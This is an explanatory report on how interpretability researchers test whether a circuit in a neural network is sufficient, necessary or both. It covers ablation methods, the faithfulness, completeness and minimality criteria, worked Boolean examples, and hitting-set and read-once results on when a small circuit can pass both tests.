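# Can a minimal sufficient circuit in a neural network also be a necessary one?

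## What are sufficient and necessary circuits, and how are they tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers usually explain a behaviour, such as adding two-digit numbers or making a verb agree with its subject, by proposing a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts that they think produces it. They can test a proposed circuit with two experiments. If they disable everything except the circuit and the behaviour remains, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour. If they disable only the circuit and the behaviour disappears, the circuit is necessary for it.

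Tests of sufficiency and necessity check different things. If a network holds two copies of a mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. A part that carries out one step of a longer computation may be necessary but do nothing useful alone. Chang and Bergen (2025) use these cases in *Bigram Subnetworks* to argue that a claim about a circuit's function needs both tests.

### The network as a graph

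Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

The model has 12 layers between input and output. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP reads a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it, so later components can use the output of any earlier one. These components are the nodes of a graph, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, experimenters can cut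 the edges one by one, changing what head A contributes to head B's input without changing what it contributes to any other component's input.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but Chang and Bergen switch single weights on and off, choosing from about 85 million in the same model. The choice also determines which parts are never switched off. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which set the pattern for later work, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched only among attention heads and left the MLPs running. The model cannot do their task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so when they say a set of heads can do the task, they mean with the MLPs' help.

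### One task and its score

The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49 per cent, since a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "his".

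In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to these experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than other scores. A component that makes names in general more likely raises the logits of both the right and the wrong name, so its effect cancels in the subtraction. The score is also continuous, so it can show a component's partial contribution even when the model's top guess stays the same. However, the score can rise because the wrong name's logit fell, even if the right name's logit did not rise, and general damage to the model can cause this.

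### How to switch a component off

Disabling a component, or ablating it, means overwriting its output while the network runs. The experimenter has to decide what to write there instead.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing it can disrupt computations unrelated to names. They found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This erases whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant. Every sentence in the task repeats one name, so averaging over task sentences would have preserved that fact and, with it, part of the answer. They therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names.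 They took each average within a single template to preserve the grammar of each position.

A third method replaces the component's output with its output from a run on one other input, called the corrupted prompt. For the Mary sentence, this might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend this method, partly because it keeps the network's values closer to ones it really produces, and partly because the experimenter controls exactly what changes. But a narrow change can hide a component's role. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both prompts repeat a name, though not the same one. A head that detects only whether a name is repeated gives the same output on both, so swapping its outputs will make it look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest narrow changes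 for exploring and wide ones, such as replacing all the names, for confirming a finished circuit.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) defend zero ablation in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, arguing that averages and borrowed values still carry traces of the original information, and that only zeros remove a component completely. The disagreement matters because a circuit can pass a test under one kind of ablation and fail it under another.

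### The two tests as formulas

M is the whole network, C is a circuit, and M ∖ C is everything outside the circuit. F(S) is the average logit difference when the components in S run normally and all the others are off. F(M) is 3.56. F(∅), the score with every component off, should be near zero on this task, because the model then has no information about which name occurred twice.

The circuit is sufficient if F(C) is close to F(M). It is necessary if F(M ∖ C) is close to F(∅). Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put both on a common scale:

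faithfulness(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

kill(C) = (F(M) − F(M ∖ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

"Faithfulness" is the field's usual word for sufficiency, and "kill" is the name used here for necessity. A perfect circuit scores 1 on each. For example, a hypothetical circuit might score 3.2 by itself, while the network scores 2.5 without it and the empty circuit's score, F(∅), is zero. The hypothetical circuit's faithfulness is 0.90 and its kill is 0.30, which means it reaches 90% of the full network's score alone, but the network still reaches 70% without it.

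Neither scale has an agreed pass mark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest 90 per cent of the model's performance as an example of a sensible target, because recovering the last few per cent tends to require many components with tiny effects. Faithfulness can also go above 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the model's score for the right name, so a circuit that leaves them out may outperform the full network.

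Ablating a component that the network needs for every task will also end the behaviour being tested, so a high kill score doesn't by itself show that the component is specific to that behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much the same ablation reduces the model's performance on other tasks, and subtract the average reduction from the kill score.

### Noising and denoising

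The experimenter can use a corrupted prompt to test for necessity or sufficiency. Noising starts from the clean prompt, about Mary and John, and overwrites chosen components with their values from the corrupted run. If the logit difference collapses, those components were necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and overwrites chosen components with their values from the clean run, and if the logit difference returns, those components were sufficient to restore the behaviour.

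Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are asymmetric. Suppose components A and B both feed a later component. If the later component needs both inputs, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough, denoising A or B alone restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it because the other input is still intact. Testing components one at a time will therefore miss backups when noising and joint requirements when denoising.

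A second asymmetry is that denoising can show a component to be sufficient even when it depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination by making "Prize" a more likely output. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but the value pasted into the neuron came from a clean run, and the neuron could not have produced it there if the head hadn't copied "Nobel" first.

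So denoising can pick out a late part of a circuit and make it look like the whole circuit. The stricter test of sufficiency noises everything outside the circuit and lets the circuit's components recompute their values. The faithfulness formula above is based on this test. Noising can therefore test both properties, since noising the circuit shows whether it is necessary and noising everything else shows whether it is sufficient.

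### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their own circuit, a set of 26 heads, by three criteria. The first is the sufficiency test without the rescaling.

**Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For their circuit the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the network's score. They did not think faithfulness alone was enough, and illustrated why with a toy network that runs two identical, separate mechanisms, C₁ and C₂, side by side and gives the right output if either one works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of what the network uses, so they added a second criterion.

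**Completeness:** for every subset K of C, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small.

The circuit and the network should behave similarly after losing the same components K. C₁ fails this test when K is all of C₁, because the circuit then has nothing left and stops working, while the network still works using C₂.

The third criterion guards against padding.

**Minimality** requires that, for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

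Each component must therefore make a difference, either in the full circuit or after some other components are removed. The set K accounts for backups. In the circuit made of C₁ and C₂ together, removing a component of C₁ changes nothing as long as C₂ works, but that component becomes essential once C₂ is removed.

The completeness criterion is demanding and the hardest to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets, then whole groups of heads with similar functions, and then ten subsets that a greedy search had built to make the gap as wide as possible. The random subsets and the groups gave small gaps, so the circuit looked complete until the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the network's full score.

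Two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, Niels and Iván, found stranger behaviour in the formulas. In one of their examples, a node A performs the task perfectly by itself, and two other nodes, which always output −1 and +1, cancel each other. All three nodes together count as faithful, complete and minimal, since removing any one of them ruins the score. Yet A alone also passes all three criteria. Oddly, the circuit made of A and the +1 node fails the completeness test, which is meant to detect missing parts, but passes when the +1 node is removed.

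### A simpler measure of completeness

Later papers mostly kept the term "completeness" but measured it differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still defines it as capturing all the components the model uses for the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that a faithful circuit may lack important components, including some that work against the right answer. Yu and colleagues considered testing every subset intractable and sampling subsets unreliable, so they instead remove the circuit and measure how well the rest of the network performs. If the circuit is complete, the rest should do no better than chance.

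Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

completeness(C) = (F(M ∖ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

and here the ideal value is 0. With the same ablation and the same pool of components, this is 1 minus the kill score. Completeness in the newer sense is thus the necessity test under another name.

The formula of Wang and colleagues reduces to the necessity test, |F(∅) − F(M ∖ C)|, when K = C, and to faithfulness, |F(C) − F(M)|, when K = ∅. Niels and Iván criticize the overlap with faithfulness because the criteria ought to measure separate things. Wang and colleagues' older criterion includes both basic tests as extreme cases and adds a condition for every subset in between. A circuit that meets it in full is both sufficient and necessary.

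The reverse does not hold. Suppose one head, D, detects the repeated name, and two heads, N₁ and N₂, can each copy the other name to the output if they receive D's signal. The circuit {D, N₁} does the task by itself, so it is sufficient. Removing it from the network leaves N₂ without a signal, which ends the behaviour, so the circuit is also necessary. But if only N₁ is removed, the circuit has only D left and fails, while the network still has D and N₂ and succeeds. The circuit is therefore badly incomplete by the older measure, because it lacks N₂, even though it gets a perfect score on the newer one.

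Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare the two measures and adopt the simpler one. The right measure depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a full inventory of the mechanisms behind a behaviour needs to include N₂, but someone who wants to know where to intervene to stop the behaviour can leave it out. Niels and Iván, discussing a similar network, think there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include every backup.

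### Minimal and smallest

The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues rules out useless components, but not circuits that are larger than they need to be. For example, C₁ and C₂ together pass it, although either one is sufficient alone. In the ordinary mathematical sense, a sufficient circuit is minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and smallest if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer components. A smallest circuit is always minimal, but a minimal circuit can have many more components than a smallest one.

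Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate these notions with a network of six nodes. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of its nodes by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕). XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1, so any value combined with itself cancels to 0. The nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

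In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ contributes nothing, so the output is x₂. An ablated node outputs 0. A circuit is sufficient if it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Sufficient circuit | What can go without loss | Term used by Hadad and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {v₁, v₆} | v₆ | quasi-minimal: at least one removal breaks it |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | no single node, but v₂ and v₃ together | locally minimal: every single removal breaks it |
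| {v₂, v₄} | nothing | subset-minimal: no proper subset is sufficient |
| {v₁} | nothing | cardinally minimal: no sufficient circuit is smaller |

In the second row, removing v₂ or v₃ from {v₁, v₂, v₃} changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₁ changes it to 0. A researcher who removed only one node at a time would conclude that the circuit could not shrink. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is sufficient by itself. In the third row, {v₂, v₄} is sufficient because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Unlike the circuit in the second row, it is minimal, but it has twice as many nodes as the smallest circuit, {v₁}.

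Both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} also pass the necessity test here, because removing either one makes the remaining nodes cancel to a constant 0. The two circuits have no node in common. Although {v₂, v₄} is sufficient on its own, removing v₁ leaves v₃ and v₅ running as well, and they interfere with what v₂ and v₄ compute.

### How researchers look for circuits

Chen and colleagues sort circuit-finding methods into three families. Greedy removal starts from the whole network and tests components one at a time, dropping each one whose removal leaves the behaviour within tolerance. Gradient estimates use one or a few backward passes to compute how steeply the score changes with each component, then predict the effect of an ablation from that slope, which avoids a separate experiment for each component. Learned masks give every component an adjustable switch between 0 and 1. The network stays frozen while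 the switches are trained to preserve the behaviour with as few of them on as possible.

On the XOR network, greedy removal drops v₆ and then stops, leaving five nodes even though one would be sufficient. This happens because adding a component can make a sufficient circuit insufficient: {v₁} is sufficient, but {v₁, v₂} is not. A test is monotone if adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that under a monotone test, a single greedy pass always ends in a minimal circuit. Suppose it ended in a circuit C that contained a smaller sufficient circuit C′. Then C would have a component that C′ lacks. When the search tested that component, everything in C′ was still present, so the circuit would have remained sufficient without the component and the search would have dropped it. The proof does not guarantee that the minimal circuit is one of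 the smallest sufficient circuits.

As Chen and colleagues describe them, most of these methods look for a circuit below a set size that matches the network's output as closely as possible. This objective rewards a circuit for being sufficient, but not for being necessary. Some methods do consider necessity. Yu and colleagues add a penalty when the rest of the network still performs above chance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues train their search mainly on the effect of noising the circuit.

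A circuit can easily pass both tests if it can be any size. Chang and Bergen point out that the whole network is both sufficient and necessary for everything it does, because it reproduces its own behaviour and switching all of it off ends that behaviour. But a circuit containing all 144 heads explains nothing, so the question is whether a small circuit can pass both tests.

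## When can one circuit be both sufficient and necessary?

The question has exact answers if the tests for sufficiency and necessity each give a yes or no. A set of components passes if it still produces the behaviour, within a fixed tolerance, when it runs alone. The full network M passes and the empty set fails. A circuit C is sufficient if C passes, and necessary if the rest of the network, M ∖ C, fails. Real scores are graded, so a yes-or-no test needs a cut-off. The results below hold for any cut-off, as long as both tests use the same one.

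There are four possible outcomes for a circuit and the rest of the network:

- If both pass, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, as when a network holds two copies of a mechanism.
- If both fail, each is necessary and neither is sufficient, as when they carry out two steps of one computation.
- If the circuit passes and the rest fails, the circuit is both sufficient and necessary, and the rest is neither.
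- If the circuit fails and the rest passes, the circuit is neither and the rest is both.

Most of what follows also assumes that the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a circuit never turns a pass into a fail. The XOR network violates this assumption, and real networks can too.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Return to the three-head network, in which N₁ and N₂ can each copy the right name to the output but both need D's signal. The minimal sufficient circuits are {D, N₁} and {D, N₂}. A researcher could call a set of components necessary here for any of three reasons:

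- **Ablating the set ends the behaviour.** This is the experimental test. {N₁, N₂} passes it, and so does {D}.
- **The set is a blocking set**, so it shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. {N₁, N₂} qualifies, because each sufficient circuit contains N₁ or N₂.
- **Every member of the set is indispensable**, so each one belongs to every sufficient circuit. {D} qualifies but {N₁, N₂} does not, since the network can do without either copying head.

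Under a monotone test, ablating a set ends the behaviour exactly when the set is a blocking set. If C is a blocking set, every sufficient circuit shares a member with C. The rest of the network shares none, so it is not sufficient, and ablating C ends the behaviour. If C is not a blocking set, some sufficient circuit lies entirely within the rest of the network. By monotonicity, the rest of the network is also sufficient, so ablating C does not end the behaviour.

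The equivalence is useful because it replaces a check against every sufficient circuit in the network, of which there may be very many, with a single ablation. Hadad and colleagues use it in one of their algorithms, which looks for blocking sets by ablating small sets of components from the full network. Without monotonicity, the equivalence can fail. In the XOR network, ablating v₁ ends the behaviour, but {v₁} is not a blocking set because {v₂, v₄} is sufficient and does not contain v₁.

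A component is indispensable exactly when it forms a blocking set by itself, so under a monotone test a researcher can find all the indispensable components by ablating each component once. Any non-empty set of indispensable components is a blocking set, but a blocking set need not contain any indispensable components, as the copying heads show.

The literature uses "necessary" for all of these properties. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) formally define a necessary circuit as a set that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, which makes it a blocking set. In a figure caption, however, they describe necessary circuits as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, which are the indispensable components. They treat plain ablation as a separate problem, which they describe as finding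 the neurons that are necessary "in the current configuration of the network". For the three-head network, {N₁, N₂} is a necessary circuit by their formal definition but not by their caption. From here on, "necessary" without qualification means that ablating the set ends the behaviour, which under a monotone test also makes it a blocking set.

### No disjoint alternative

The equivalence implies that, under a monotone test, **a sufficient circuit is necessary exactly when no other sufficient circuit is disjoint from it**. For example, {D, N₁} passes both tests even though {D, N₂} is also sufficient, because the two circuits share D.

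Therefore, if every two sufficient circuits in a network overlap, all of them are necessary, including the smallest. If two of them are disjoint, neither is necessary. A circuit's necessity depends on what else the network contains, so studying the circuit in isolation cannot establish it.

The same statement holds with the two properties exchanged, so a necessary circuit is sufficient exactly when no other necessary circuit is disjoint from it. Suppose C is necessary but not sufficient. Running C alone means ablating everything outside it, and this ends the behaviour because C is not sufficient. Everything outside C is therefore a second necessary circuit, disjoint from C. Conversely, if a second necessary circuit lies outside C, running C alone ablates that circuit and ends the behaviour, so C is not sufficient.

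Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran an experiment that bears on this version. Three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing each subset's activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" A subset flips the answer if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

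Yavuz calls a flipping subset sufficient because overwriting it is enough to change the answer. In this report's terms the subset is necessary, because ablating it ends the correct behaviour. Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped 28 answers across the three models. For 17 of these, Yavuz found two disjoint flipping subsets: 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. If the test is monotone, neither subset in such a pair can be sufficient in this report's sense.

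For the other 11 questions, any two flipping subsets share at least one neuron, so if overwriting one subset flips the answer, overwriting the rest of the 12 neurons does not. Every flipping subset for those questions is therefore both sufficient and necessary, at least when only the 12 neurons can be ablated and the rest of the model keeps running. That is a major restriction, because Yavuz chose the neurons for their estimated or measured effect on the answer and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

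Disjoint flipping subsets were more common when the right answer's logit lead was small. They appeared for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Smaller sets of neurons can overturn a small lead, and smaller sets can more easily be disjoint. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and presents the pattern as exploratory.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example with much larger circuits. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Each alone picks the right name every time. Removing one of them from the model lowers accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Both circuits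 therefore pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity, and under a monotone test they would have to overlap.

The two circuits share only 96 edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Passing both tests therefore leaves much of a circuit's membership undetermined, because one shared component can be enough to make two circuits necessary even if the rest of their members differ completely.

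### Circuits made only of indispensable components

A researcher might want more than this, namely a circuit in which every component is one that the network cannot do without. **A sufficient circuit consists only of indispensable components exactly when it is the only minimal sufficient circuit in the network.**

Suppose every member of a sufficient circuit C is indispensable. Then every sufficient circuit contains all of C. No proper subset of C can be sufficient, so C is minimal. Any other sufficient circuit contains C plus extra components, so C is the only minimal one. Conversely, suppose C is the only minimal sufficient circuit. Any sufficient circuit can be reduced to a minimal one by removing components until no further set of components can be removed without losing sufficiency. That minimal circuit must be C, so every sufficient circuit contains C, and every member of C is indispensable.

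This proof does not use monotonicity. If the test is also monotone, a set passes exactly when it contains all of C, so the behaviour depends only on an AND over the members of C.

The more usual case, where alternatives exist, also arises in the philosophy of causation. In the 1960s J. L. Mackie argued that when people call a short circuit the cause of a house fire, they usually mean that it was an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The short circuit could not start the fire without flammable material nearby, the two together were enough, and the fire could also have started in some other way. Head N₁ is also an INUS condition. It is not sufficient alone, {D, N₁} is not sufficient without it, and the network can use {D, N₂} instead. {D, N₁} is unnecessary in Mackie's sense, which requires only that some other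 sufficient condition exists, but it still passes the ablation test.

The indirect object circuits of Chen, Jin and colleagues show how far apart blocking sets and indispensable components can be in a trained model. By intersecting many of the circuits they had found, and then searching within the intersection, they arrived at three edges. These run from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Alone, the three edges pick the right name in 86.7 per cent of sentences. The researchers then removed them in every combination from the otherwise intact model:

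| Edges removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

None of the three edges is indispensable, but any two of them form a necessary set. This is odd because the edges form a chain, so cutting one should do as much damage as cutting all three. At least some of the edges must therefore also affect the output in other ways.

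The test is also not monotone on this network. Chen, Jin and colleagues restricted the task to sentences with one order of names, and for each of the two orders their search found accurate circuits that contain none of the three edges. The model without the three edges contains all of those circuits, so it would handle both orders if the test were monotone. But its accuracy is 31 per cent, so some of the remaining edges must interfere.

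### How large a circuit has to be

Under a monotone test, enlarging a circuit preserves both sufficiency and necessity. The remaining question is how small a circuit can be before it loses one of these properties.

Suppose a network has n interchangeable components and needs any k of them to produce a behaviour. The smallest sufficient circuits have k components. Ablating a circuit stops the behaviour when fewer than k components remain, so the smallest necessary circuits have n − k + 1. A circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary when its size is at least the larger of k and n − k + 1.

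When the network needs all n of its components (k = n), they form an AND. Any single component is necessary, but only the full set is sufficient. When it needs just one (k = 1), they form an OR, and any single component is sufficient but only the full set is necessary. In both cases, a circuit must include every component to pass both tests. The smallest sufficient circuit and the smallest necessary circuit are the same size when n = 2k − 1, which means the network needs a bare majority of its components. The simplest case with more than one component in the circuit is a network that needs two of its three components. Any two are sufficient, and they are also necessary because removing them leaves only one.

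Components in a real network are rarely interchangeable. Suppose instead that information can reach the output along four separate paths of three edges each, and that any one path is enough. A smallest sufficient circuit is one path, with 3 edges. A smallest necessary set has 4 edges, one from each path. A circuit that is both must contain one whole path and an edge from each of the other three, so it needs 3 + 3 = 6 edges.

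| What the behaviour needs | Smallest sufficient | Smallest necessary | Smallest that is both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any 1 of 4 components (OR) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Any 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Any 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All 4 (AND) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any 1 of 4 paths of 3 edges | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Let s be the size of a smallest sufficient circuit and b the size of a smallest necessary one. By the same reasoning, the smallest circuit that is both sufficient and necessary has at least as many components as the larger of s and b, and at most s + b − 1. The upper limit holds because the union of a smallest sufficient circuit and a smallest necessary one is both sufficient and necessary, and the two share at least one component. Majority tests reach the lower limit, and the four paths reach the upper one.

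So if s and b are both small, a small circuit that passes both tests must exist. Redundancy is a problem because it raises b. With a hundred separate paths instead of four, a single path would still be sufficient, but a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary would need 102 edges, 99 of them included only to disable the other paths. Such a circuit would be a poor description of how the network produces the behaviour, even with perfect scores on both tests.

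Requiring both properties also does not guarantee a unique circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the smallest OR, in which nodes A and B both copy the input and the output is 1 if either node is 1. It includes a proof that choosing the smallest sufficient circuit does not give a unique answer, since {A} and {B} are equally small. Requiring necessity as well leaves only {A, B}. But in the two-of-three network, three different pairs are both sufficient and necessary. In the four-path network, 108 different six-edge circuits are both, since each consists of one of the four whole paths and one of the three edges from each of the other three paths (4 × 3³ = 108).

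### Hitting sets

The sufficient circuits and the blocking sets of a network determine each other. One set "hits" another if they share at least one member. By definition, a blocking set hits every sufficient circuit. Under a monotone test, any set that hits every blocking set is also sufficient, because if a set C were not sufficient, everything outside C would be a blocking set that C does not hit.

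Hadad and colleagues state that, under a monotone test, a smallest set that hits all blocking sets is a smallest sufficient circuit, and a smallest set that hits all sufficient circuits is a smallest blocking set. Golumbic and Gurvich's *Read-once functions*, a textbook chapter on Boolean functions, gives the matching result for minimal sets. The minimal blocking sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient circuit, and the minimal sufficient circuits are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal blocking set.

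In the three-head network, the minimal sufficient circuits are {D, N₁} and {D, N₂}. The minimal sets that hit both circuits are {D} and {N₁, N₂}. These are the minimal blocking sets, and {D} is the smallest. Conversely, any set that hits both blocking sets must contain D and at least one copying head, so the minimal ones are the sufficient circuits {D, N₁} and {D, N₂}.

A sufficient circuit must contain at least one component from every necessary set, so a researcher can put a lower bound on the size of sufficient circuits without finding one. For example, if ablations identify five necessary sets, no two of which overlap, every sufficient circuit has at least five components. Hadad and colleagues built their search for the smallest circuits on bounds of this kind. In some runs, the size of a circuit found by greedy removal equaled the bound, which proves that no sufficient circuit is smaller.

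### Minimal in both respects

Chang and Bergen describe the ideal circuit as necessary, sufficient and minimal. If "minimal" means that no proper subset is both sufficient and necessary, every network with the behaviour has such a circuit. A researcher can start with the whole network and remove components until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency or necessity. A stricter reading would require that no proper subset has even one of these properties.

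**A circuit can meet this stricter standard, but only under demanding conditions.** Let E be everything outside the circuit C. For C to be a minimal sufficient circuit, C must pass but fail if any one of its components is removed. For C to be a minimal necessary circuit, E must fail but pass if any one component of C is added. So the circuit needs all of its components when it runs alone, but any one of them is enough when the rest of the network is intact.

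Such a circuit can have several members only if none of them is indispensable. For any two members v and w, E together with w passes and does not contain v, so the network can do without v. A circuit of several indispensable parts therefore cannot be minimal as a necessary circuit, because any one of those parts is already a necessary set.

The two-of-three network meets the stricter standard. Its minimal sufficient circuits and minimal necessary sets are the same three pairs. A less symmetrical example comes from a function that Golumbic and Gurvich use for another purpose. Components a, b, c and d produce the behaviour if a and b are both intact, or b and c, or c and d. The pair {b, c} is sufficient, and neither member is sufficient alone. The pair is also necessary, because removing both leaves only a and d, which can't produce the behaviour. Neither member is necessary alone, because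 c and d still produce the behaviour without b, and a and b still produce it without c.

In both examples the components take part in several overlapping combinations, which is essential. A monotone test is read-once if it can be written as a formula of ANDs and ORs in which each component appears exactly once. The three-head network is read-once because its formula is D AND (N₁ OR N₂), and the four-path network is read-once because it is an OR of four separate ANDs. The two-of-three test is not read-once, because any such formula for it must contain some component more than once.

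Vladimir Gurvich proved in 1977 that a monotone test is read-once exactly when every minimal sufficient set shares exactly one member with every minimal blocking set. *Recognizing Read-Once Functions from Depth-Three Formulas* (Kozachinskiy, 2018) states the theorem compactly, and Golumbic and Gurvich prove it in full.

The direction that matters here is that if a formula is read-once, any minimal sufficient set and any minimal blocking set share exactly one component. Such a formula can be drawn as a tree in which each component is one leaf. Working down from the top, a minimal sufficient set takes every branch at an AND and one branch at an OR, while a minimal blocking set takes one branch at an AND and every branch at an OR. So at any gate both sets reach, they have exactly one branch in common. Following the common branches down from the top leads to exactly one leaf, which is the shared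 component.

Under a read-once test, a minimal sufficient set and a minimal blocking set share exactly one component, so a circuit that is both has only one component. That component controls the behaviour completely. Any set that contains it passes, by monotonicity, and any set without it fails, because even the rest of the network together fails.

The theorem also determines the minimum size of a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary. Such a circuit contains a minimal sufficient set and a minimal blocking set. Under a read-once test, these sets share only one member, so the circuit has at least s + b − 1 components. This matches the upper limit found above, so the smallest such circuit in a read-once network always has exactly s + b − 1 components, as with the six edges in the four-path network.

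A test that is not read-once may have no circuit that is both minimal sufficient and minimal necessary. In a three-of-four network, the minimal sufficient circuits have three members and the minimal necessary sets have two, so no circuit can be both. Kozachinskiy uses this case to illustrate the theorem, since {w₁, w₂, w₃} and {w₁, w₂} share two members. *On linear rewriting systems for Boolean logic* (2016) includes the general result that an "any k of n" test is read-once only when it is a plain OR or AND.

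How rare circuits that are minimal in both respects are depends on how the network reuses its parts. Of the nine monotone tests in which three components all matter, eight are read-once. The ninth passes when at least two of the three components are present, and it is the only one that allows such a circuit. With four components, only 52 of 114 tests are read-once, and the share keeps falling as the number of components grows. A network made of separate modules, each with its own job, would be close to read-once. Such circuits could exist in a network where the same heads and neurons serve several alternative routes, because that network would not be close to read-once.

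### How often trained networks have a unique circuit

Every component of a sufficient circuit can be indispensable only if the network has just one minimal sufficient circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for unique explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They listed the possible circuits, each a set of neurons and connections linking the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and counted it as perfect if it gave the right answer on all the validation data.

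One network contained 85 perfect circuits. In another, a search with no limit on circuit size found 59. Across many networks trained to compute simple logic gates, the average was 52.3, or 28.6 when the researchers added random noise to the training inputs. Most of these searches skipped circuits that kept more than about 70 per cent of the network's parts, so their counts are lower bounds.

These figures are weaker evidence against a unique minimal circuit than they look, because Méloux and colleagues counted every perfect circuit, not just the minimal ones. Under a monotone test, a network with one minimal circuit and six irrelevant connections would have 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits, since each irrelevant connection could be included or left out. A count of 59 or 85 is therefore compatible with very few minimal circuits, or even one.

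Other results from the same networks are more direct evidence of real alternatives. XOR is true when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, so a network can compute it from those two intermediate results. In the network with 59 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues swapped activations between inputs to look for neurons that behaved like each intermediate result. Two of the three neurons in the first hidden layer could each serve as "A or B". This kind of duplication gives a network several minimal circuits, although the researchers did not test whether the network could still compute XOR after losing either neuron.

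They also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow tail of three layers with three neurons each and a single output. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only the tail and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue into any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209. This count also includes circuits with unnecessary components.

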